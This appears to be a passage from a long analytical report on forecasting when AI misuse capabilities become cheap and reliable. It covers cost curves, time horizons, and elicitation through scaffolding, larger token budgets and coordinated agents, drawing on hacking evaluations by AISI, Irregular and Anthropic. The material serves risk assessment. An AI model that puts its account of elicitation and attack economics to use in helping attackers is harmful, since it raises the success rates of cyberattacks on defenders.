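A technology's total cost can stop falling when only part of it gets cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades of data. They expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, both panel costs and the other building costs have fallen by about 12% a year, and they expect it to reach $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050.

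The same arithmetic applies to the misuse of AI. Suppose an attack takes $900 of computation and $100 of human work, and computation becomes ten times cheaper each year. The total cost falls to $190 after one year and $109 after two, but it never falls below the $100 of human work. This fixed cost may be much larger when the task involves physical work, such as synthesizing viruses in a laboratory.

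### The technologies that left no record

The cost databases leave out most failures. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they could find at least ten consecutive years of data on both its cost and its production. An invention that someone demonstrated once and then abandoned has no such data. Drawing conclusions from a sample that contains mainly successes is called survivorship bias, and it affects other fields too. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) warns that databases of public investments omit proposed projects that were never carried out.

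Farmer and Lafond removed more of the disappointing cases because they wanted to study technologies that were improving. Of their original 66 technologies, they dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. That was reasonable for their question, but it means their results describe how costs fall in technologies where a decline is already under way.

The share of technologies that become cheaper after a crude start should be calculated from every technology that reached a proof of concept. The figure of 80% (53 out of 66) omits those that stalled too early to leave a record, and nobody knows how many there were. The table shows how the percentage depends on that number.

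| Stalled technologies missing from the data | Share of all technologies that became cheaper |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% |
| 66 | 40% |
| 200 | 20% |
| 600 | 8% |

The 80% figure is a fair starting point for products that have already sold well for several years, because they resemble the products in the database. This now includes AI models in general. A lower figure is a better starting point for a capability that one laboratory has demonstrated once, unless the capability comes from skills that AI companies already sell.

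Once a technology is established, forecasters may be too pessimistic about its costs. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which both experts and models based on Wright's and Moore's laws tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. People remember failures such as Concorde and fusion because they were spectacular, so three such cases can't show how often technologies stall.

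Survivorship bias also affects the AI price studies. Epoch AI could fit a line only to scores that cheaper models later matched, so the published rates describe capabilities that became cheaper. A forecaster also needs to know how many expensive results nobody has yet matched at a lower price.

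## Whether rare success becomes reliable success

For someone who needs a system to work the first time, falling costs matter less than whether a system that succeeds occasionally will later succeed nearly always.

### One success in many tries, or success in all of them

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* tries succeed is *p*^*k*. At 5% a try, 60 tries are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success, but the chance that two particular tries both succeed is one in 400.

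An agent completes a long task only if every step works. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. To complete the task 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.74% of the time, which means reducing its error rate per step by a factor of about 20.

Retries can help here too, if the agent can tell when a step has failed. With one extra try at each step, the 95% agent gets each step right 99.75% of the time and completes the whole task 95% of the time. With unlimited retries, even an agent that gets only 5% of steps right could finish, after about 400 attempted steps on average. Without retries, its chance of finishing would be about one in 10^26. Success on a long task depends on both the agent's error rate and how often it notices its errors.

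All of this assumes that the tries are independent, and in practice they are not. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which a model's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An average success rate of 5% could mean that a system has a 5% chance of solving any task on each try, or that it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest. Sixty tries at a chosen task would give a 95% chance of success in the first case, but only 5% in the second, the same as a single try. Only repeated runs at the same task can distinguish the two cases.

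### When failure costs more than another attempt

A low success rate does more than raise the cost per success if a failure can alert the target. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability *d* of being noticed, after which the defenders close the route for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens eventually succeeds with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

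| Chance that a failure alerts the target | Tool works 5% of the time | Tool works 50% of the time | Tool works 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 34% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 100% | 5% | 50% | 95% |

In the top row, an attacker can make up for a poor tool by spending more. In the other rows, spending more can't raise the share of targets breached above a certain limit. If each failure has a 10% chance of being detected, a tool that works 5% of the time can get into at most about a third of targets, while one that works half the time can get into about nine in ten.

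The limit applies only when the attacker needs a particular target. A criminal willing to settle for any of a thousand companies can try each one once and expect to break into about 50, even if every failure alerts the company.

### The constant-hazard model

Forecasting how long a rare success will take to become reliable requires a rule for how success rates change as models improve. The simplest comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), which reanalysed METR's early data. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of work for a skilled human. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. One would expect it if a task consists of many small parts and failing any one of them means failing the task.

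An agent's 50% time horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. If the horizon is *H*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

success rate = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

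horizon at *p* = *H* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.014 times as long. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The next table applies Ord's model to those figures. The last two columns show how much later the stricter horizon reaches a given length than the 50% horizon does, one using METR's latest doubling time and the other using its earlier estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

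| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 27 hours | Delay, doubling every 3.6 months | Delay, doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours | 6 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours | 10 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 0.014 | 23 minutes | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 2.3 minutes | 34 months | 66 months |

The same model can be used to estimate how long a rare success would take to become reliable. If an agent completes a task 5% of the time, its horizon has to grow about fourfold before the success rate reaches 50%, and 58-fold before it reaches 95%. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, reaching 50% would take 8 months and reaching 95% would take 21, so most of the wait comes after the agent already succeeds half the time.

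### How well the model fits

METR's measured 80% horizons have been shorter than Ord's model predicts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found them to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, compared with about three times in the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. For GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong. The gap looked wider still by spring 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence, and the longest 80% horizon of any model was 1.5 hours.

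Some of that gap may come from the curve METR fits to its results. METR (2026) reported that, for recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Applied in full, these changes would reduce a 50% horizon of 12 hours to 7.8 hours and raise an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours to 3 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would then be 0.38, slightly above Ord's prediction. If the 50% horizon is still four to six times the 80% horizon, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours.

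Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added one more number, *k*, to the model:

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*H*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. If *k* is below 1, failure becomes less likely per minute as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6. With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is closer to what METR measured.

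The change makes high reliability look much further away. Starting from 27 hours, the 99% horizon drops from 23 minutes to about a minute and a half. The time for a 5% success rate to reach 95% rises from 21 months to 35. But METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord reports that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. Ord therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

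Zhao argues that these curves can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent fails the hard ones early, so the tasks it is still working on later tend to be easy, and the risk of failure appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in 2025.

Repeated runs give some further evidence. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, tasks with a 50% chance of success in all four of four runs should be four times shorter than tasks with a 50% chance of success in a single run. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found they were only about 2.3 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this would mean that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, which is the opposite of Ord's revised view.

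That conclusion holds only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this on two open-weight models by doubling the number of steps and comparing accuracy on the shared early steps. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps when the task was longer. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. The tasks were artificial, but the result suggests that an agent that gets 95% of steps right in short tests may do worse on a 20-step task than the 36% calculated above.

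### How far to trust the doubling time

The 3.6-month doubling time is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times that METR uses to measure task length. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The best horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling every 4.2 months, although METR measured the two horizons on different sets of tasks.

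In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, Cotra thought the January forecasts were too conservative. The 24-hour median now looks close to the 27-hour figure, though the harder task set makes the comparison uncertain.

Some doublings can be much harder than others even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data fit several shapes of growth, and that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. If so, the doubling time may describe the past well but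 be of little use for predicting the next two years.

METR's figures also apply mainly to software tasks that a computer can score. Its November update included some tasks that need judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

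The writer Ramez Naam thinks that horizons on real work are far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research tasks. Its ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An extrapolation from general benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure.

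That comparison exaggerates METR's error, because 26.7 hours at 80% success is far more than METR's measurements imply. An 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours would be 22 to 34 times the OpenAI figure. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks at some length were impossible, no model could score above 80% on them. Even so, a large gap probably remains between tidy tests and everyday work, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

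The relevant horizon for a dangerous capability depends on which kind of work the capability resembles. Exploiting a known flaw is much like METR's tests, because the attacker gets a clear signal of success. Finding a way through an unfamiliar organisation without being noticed is closer to the work Naam describes.

### Forecasting from very small success rates

Forecasters can sometimes predict reliable success long before a model achieves it. Suppose the success rate on a task grows tenfold with each new model, from 0.001% to 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. A tester who makes 100 attempts with each model will probably see no successes from the first three, about one from the fourth and about ten from the fifth. The ability will seem to have appeared suddenly, although the success rate grew by the same factor with each model.

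Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, developed a way to measure such small rates. They let a model keep answering a problem until it had succeeded a fixed number of times, usually once or twice, and estimated the success rate by dividing successes by attempts. One success gives a very rough estimate for a single problem, but the errors tend to cancel out over a large set of problems.

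They measured a series of small models in this way and found that success rates on programming problems rose smoothly with size. From that trend they predicted the score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training it, and were off by only 0.05%. On some tasks, however, performance improved faster than the usual formula predicts. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their proposed explanation, that specialised circuits inside a model become active once it reaches a certain size. It also describes later work that found suddenly appearing abilities harder to predict than others, but not impossible to predict.

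This is the best evidence that rare successes can be used to predict when reliable success will follow. But the prediction requires several comparable models, a task that software can check, and a great many attempts. If each attempt at a long task costs $10, measuring a success rate of one in 100,000 costs about $1 million. A single proof of concept gives only one point on the curve, with a wide margin of error.

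*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) instead examined how often an existing model would misbehave once people used it far more than its testers had. For each request in a test set, the researchers estimated the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the largest ones grew in a regular way as the number of requests increased, so the researchers could fit a line to them and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

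The forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many requests as the researchers had tested, including for behaviour that had never appeared in the test. A standard alternative method, which assumed the probabilities were log-normally distributed, severely underestimated how often the rare behaviour would occur.

These results concern more use of the same model, so they do not show that its success rate will rise. But rare successes may matter even if the rate stays the same, because something that happens once in a million requests will happen about a thousand times in a billion. This matters when a single success on any request can do harm, but it is little help to an attacker who needs one particular request to work.

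### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-known case of slow progress from demonstration to reliability. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself about 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none got further than eight miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google started its driverless car project, now called Waymo, in 2009, but the project did not offer the general public rides without safety drivers until 2020, in Phoenix. By 2026 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities.

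A rough calculation shows how slow this was. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every half a million miles. Going from 132 miles without a serious failure to half a million takes about 12 doublings. If Waymo had reached that level by 2020, the distance between serious failures doubled about every 15 months, roughly four times as long as the doubling time for METR's latest time horizons. The desert course had no ordinary traffic, so the real improvement was more than 12 doublings, and each took somewhat less than 15 months.

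Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, drew a general lesson from this history in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first "nine" of reliability, and that each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He said Tesla had got through two or three nines in about five years.

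Ord's original model gives the same pattern. Each nine of reliability beyond the second (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) requires the time horizon to grow about tenfold. That takes 23 months if the horizon doubles every 7 months, which is close to Karpathy's experience at Tesla, and a year if it doubles every 3.6 months. Karpathy and someone who expects reliability soon can therefore agree that every nine takes the same amount of work, and disagree mostly about how long each one takes.

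Software agents have some advantages over self-driving cars. A developer can run a programming task millions of times and score each attempt automatically, while a car must face unusual situations on real roads, where a failure can kill someone. An attacker can also look for targets on which an unreliable system happens to work, while a taxi must cope with whatever it meets. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential improvement on other kinds of task too, including driving and using a computer, but at very different levels of ability. A time horizon measured on software is therefore weak evidence of when another skill will become reliable.

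### The debate between Narayanan and Cotra

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, have made reliability central to their case. Writing in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, they and several colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They praised Google for reporting the exact cost, but Google did not report how many attempts came before the successful one. Readers could therefore tell that the agents had succeeded at least once, but not how often they would succeed again.

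A year earlier, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debated how long the gap between capability and reliability would last. Narayanan argued that agents will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real work inside organisations, and that this limits the speed of progress. He also found research tools more useful than shopping agents, because a flawed report does less damage than a wrong purchase.

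Cotra asked what Narayanan would make of an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably, but only by checking everything three times, which made it too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be very convincing, because cost barriers would not last long, but had seen no sign that more computation alone could produce such reliability. Narayanan's forecast would therefore have changed much more in response to an expensive but reliable success than to a cheap, occasional one.

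Cotra's main reply was that reliability may not have to improve step by step, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. AI systems might be unreliable because they lack one or two specific abilities, especially noticing and correcting their own mistakes and learning from few examples. Once those abilities reached human level, reliability could improve on many tasks at once.

The arithmetic suggests this is possible. Suppose the agent that makes an error on 5% of steps starts to notice and repair some of its errors.

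| Share of errors the agent repairs | Success rate on a 20-step task |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% |

The agent makes as many errors as before, but it goes from usually failing to nearly always succeeding. Narayanan accepted that a long delay was "not logically required" but still thought it the most likely outcome.

The evidence since then is mixed. METR's staff compared failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which often repeated the same unsuccessful action. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* lists this improvement and greater reliability among the main reasons for longer horizons. The 80% horizon also doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, every 204 days compared with 207, so reliability was not falling behind on METR's tasks.

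But that progress was gradual. If agents had suddenly become as good as people at recovering from errors, their success rates should have started to decline more like people's as tasks got longer. People's success rates fall more slowly with task length, with a *k* of about 0.37 in Hamilton's analysis, while the values for AI agents stayed near 0.6 as models improved. This is only weak evidence against Cotra, because differences between tasks and between people also affect *k*, as Zhao's and Ord's objections imply.

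Narayanan's argument is also weaker for misuse than for ordinary business. Companies wait for reliable products, then have to reorganise their work around them. Cotra pointed out that regulation and customer preferences do not hold back harmful uses in the same way, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker can skip slow adoption. They expect the harm to depend instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability.

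## How much more can be drawn from the same model

The success rates in the previous section rose mostly because developers released better models, but people also find better ways to use existing models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed about 33% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model.

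If a team gets a model to carry out an attack with a simple scaffold and a small budget, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Anyone with a better scaffold or more money could copy the team's method, so they should do at least as well, provided that the team wasn't just lucky and that the model stays available in the same form.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between two effects of further training, which can make a model more reliable at something it already sometimes does or make new behaviour possible. A valid proof of concept leaves open how much more reliable or cheaper the behaviour could become without a new model. Researchers have tried to measure this in several ways.

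### Five kinds of improvement

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's main training run. They sorted them into five kinds:

1. Tools, such as teaching the model to use a calculator or a web browser.
2. Prompting, which means changing the text that the model receives, for example by adding solved examples or asking it to reason step by step.
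3. Scaffolding, which organises the model's work and passes information between copies of it.
4. Solution choice, in which the model produces many answers and some procedure picks one.
5. Data, which means producing better examples for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training.

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a programming test, so Davidson and colleagues converted both into a compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute *C* scores 40% on a test, and a technique raises its score to 55%. If a model without the technique would need an amount *C*′ to score 55%, then

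compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

In one experiment, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a second copy, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, chose the best one. Together they did better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the larger model had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute at least 26-fold.

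| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools: calculator, search engine and others | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting: step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on some tests, less on others | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding: an agent that explores many possible solutions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times higher |
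| Solution choice: picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Data: fine-tuning on puzzles that the model wrote and solved | Over 22 on programming | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, some improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at under 1% of the cost. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.05% would be $25,000. Far more people can afford those sums than the cost of training a leading model. The sums exclude the researchers' time and the higher cost of each use, which matters more to someone who wants to run the system thousands of times.

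Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. Their data came from papers whose authors had reason to choose tests that favored their technique. A large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on a particular test, so almost anything else looks good by comparison. For example, fine-tuning a model to follow instructions was worth over 3,900 times more compute when people rated its answers, but it did not improve results on many standard language tests. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning on newer models than the original paper had reported.

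The measure also can't be applied to some of the most worrying cases. A model without a scaffold can't run commands on a computer, so no amount of extra training compute would let it break into a network, and the ratio has no meaning. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many of the agents they reviewed.

### Measurements since 2023

The models in that review date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since built several of the techniques into their products. Users once had to ask models to reason step by step, but OpenAI made such reasoning part of training with o1 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions. The estimate comes from a curve relating the scores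 of OpenAI's earlier models to their training compute.

Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain, across several models and three tests of science and mathematics, was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Data from Anthropic's models suggested that roughly half of the gain came from the new training and half from letting the model think for longer, which made its output 10 to 20 times as long. About 10% of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which earlier model each reasoning model was based on.

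In a write-up for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, Eli and Joel extended the 2023 review to estimate how fast such gains accumulate. They arrived at "very rough estimates" and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They recommended experiments that test how well techniques combine, and that measure gains on tests of dangerous capabilities rather than on an average over many tasks. Testing combinations is important because nobody can say how far a model might improve in total without knowing whether the individual gains multiply.

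### Trading training for inference

Several of the techniques improve a model's results by using more compute each time it runs. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated that a developer could match a model trained with ten times as much compute by using 10 to 100 times more compute each time its own model runs (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). Equivalently, ten times more inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more training compute, as Ord writes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*.

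An expensive run today can therefore preview what a later model will do at ordinary cost. The next table shows how far in advance that preview might come, using the purely illustrative assumption that better algorithms and larger training runs are together equivalent to multiplying training compute by ten every year.

| Extra spending on each run | Equivalent increase in training compute | How far ahead the run looks |
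| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 3 to 10 times | 6 to 12 months |
| 100 times | 10 to 100 times | 1 to 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 32 to 1,000 times | 18 months to 3 years |

The o3 preview fits this pattern, since GPT-5.2 Pro matched its score a year later with far fewer tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla checked the rule against recent models in August 2026. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models in one group needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14. The increase in inference compute may be smaller than that, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and takes less compute to generate each token. Either way, the result falls within the range Villalobos and Atkinson estimated.

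The exchange typically works over a few orders of magnitude before returns diminish, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens for the models released in every half-year examined, though that number generally grew over time. The bottom row of the table may therefore be out of reach for many tasks.

For some of the hardest problems, extra inference is also a poor substitute for training. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On an easier test of tool use, the smaller model gained more. A small model that fails at a difficult attack may therefore keep failing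 no matter how long it runs.

Extra inference compute can replace the most training compute when the user can check answers easily. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that on such tasks a million times more inference compute might replace a thousand times more training compute, and they named hacking as a possible example. Davidson and colleagues describe AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that wrote many candidate programs and used tests to discard the bad ones. A small version that wrote a million candidates per problem did better than a version that wrote a thousand but was trained with about 100 times as much compute.

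All of this assumes that developers keep improving the relevant skill and do not train the next model to refuse the task.

### Larger token budgets

The most direct way to find out what more a model can do is to let it run for longer. Evaluators used to see little point in this because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. AISI and Irregular found that this changed with models released around November 2025.

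Each organisation ran older and newer models on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the agent's work. Both condensed the record of earlier steps so that the model could keep working. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that the models couldn't do these tasks.

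A simple formula expresses AISI's finding that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, *b*:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

AISI illustrates the effect with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget grows 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If that rate held, reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens.

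The first 25 points would cost about $10 a run, and gaining the next 20 would raise the cost to around $130 a run. So a model that scores low on a small budget can score much higher on one that almost anybody could afford, but each further gain costs more than the last. No run in AISI's experiment cost more than $60. Irregular's runs cost under $1 on average for easy challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

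Cheaper models may benefit too. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, said in August 2026 that less expensive models could now overtake the leading ones on hacking tasks if users gave them more time. He told CyberScoop that six months earlier, an open-weight model on a long task "would just get lost" (*AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, 2026). If he is right, a cheaper model may be able to repeat a leading model's expensive demonstration sooner than a comparison at equal budgets would suggest.

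AISI acknowledges that it ran too few attempts to measure success rates precisely and could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold. The tasks all involved hacking, so applying the rule to another dangerous capability is a guess. METR's results suggest that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

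A user can also set many agents to work together instead of giving one agent more time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested this in August by having agents search 15 open-source software projects for vulnerabilities. In the standard method, agents worked independently, each on its own section of the code. In the new method, 45 agents had identical instructions, a virtual machine each, and a shared forum. They could choose where to look, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which reports were new and valid.

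When both ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities and the coordinated group found 266. The comparison is uneven because the coordinated group used about four times as many tokens and was free to search more of the code.

| | Independent agents | Coordinated group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
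| Tokens per vulnerability | 310,000 | 102,000 |
| Tokens per vulnerability, counting only the core directories | 310,000 | about 200,000 |

About half of the group's finds were outside the core directories, where Anthropic had confined the independent agents. The last row excludes those finds but still counts all the group's tokens. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in efficiency on the core code. Much of the headline ratio of almost 13 to 1 therefore comes from the extra tokens and the wider search, although the new method included the freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find. The same set-up with Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws, so the choice of model also mattered a great deal.

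The test gives better evidence of how much the first method missed. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets of results. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If the group found about 133 flaws in the core code, including 12 of the 21 that the independent agents found, then it found about 57% of the flaws there, which implies a total of around 230. The real number is probably higher, because two methods that use the same model tend to find the same easy flaws. The independent agents found at most a tenth of the total. The group was still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate when the run ended.

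Searching for flaws suits many agents working separately because one agent's failure does not spoil another's work. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game together, which requires the parts to fit, the results were consistently bad. Telling the agents how to organise themselves made little difference. An attack made up of many independent searches may therefore gain much more from extra agents than one that needs a coordinated plan.

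### How much is left

In AISI's tests, the older models gained less from larger budgets, so a demonstration with one of them may have shown nearly all that the model could do. The argument from untapped capability is therefore stronger for recent models than for the ones behind many well-known early demonstrations. Evaluators can check whether a given model has untapped capability by raising the budget and seeing whether the success rate keeps rising.

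The gains from different techniques also overlap. If six techniques were each worth five times more training compute and the gains multiplied, together they would be worth more than 15,000 times as much. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the real total would be far lower. In one of their examples, the developers of AlphaCode added six techniques to a model one after another. Its score on programming problems rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the additions lowered it slightly, and all six together were worth only about six times more training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson also expected that combining more than two techniques would usually add little.

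A demonstration that is inefficient because its set-up was crude leaves more to draw out of the model than one that is inefficient because it used a very large budget. The single agent that attacked websites with GPT-4 in 2024 was fairly simple, and a team of agents using the same model soon exploited twice as many of the same flaws. OpenAI's largest o3 run, by contrast, had already made so many attempts at each puzzle that spending more would probably have gained little. A better method may still cut the cost of such a run a great deal, but a forecaster should not expect the same model to do much harder things.

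*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes two forecasts. One uses only results from the same simple scaffold, which compares models fairly but understates what a determined user could achieve. The other adds the best public results for each model, which brings it closer to what such a user could achieve but mixes improvements in models with improvements in scaffolds.

That mixture creates a risk of counting the same gain twice. Suppose a scaffold improves a model as much as ten times more training compute would, and the next model is expected to be ten times better. A forecaster might multiply the two and predict a hundredfold gain. But if the developer has trained the next model to do what the scaffold did, adding the scaffold may bring almost no improvement. This happened with step-by-step reasoning. In an August 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*,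 Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued that developers will also train agents to work together, so elaborate prompts for coordinating them are unlikely to last.

When a model learns to do what a scaffold did for it, the total gain is smaller than the multiplication suggests, but more people get it, because someone who could never have built the scaffold can get the same result by asking the model. This wider access matters more for forecasting when a capability will become widely available than further improvement by the few teams with the best scaffolds.

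### How safety policies allow for untapped capability

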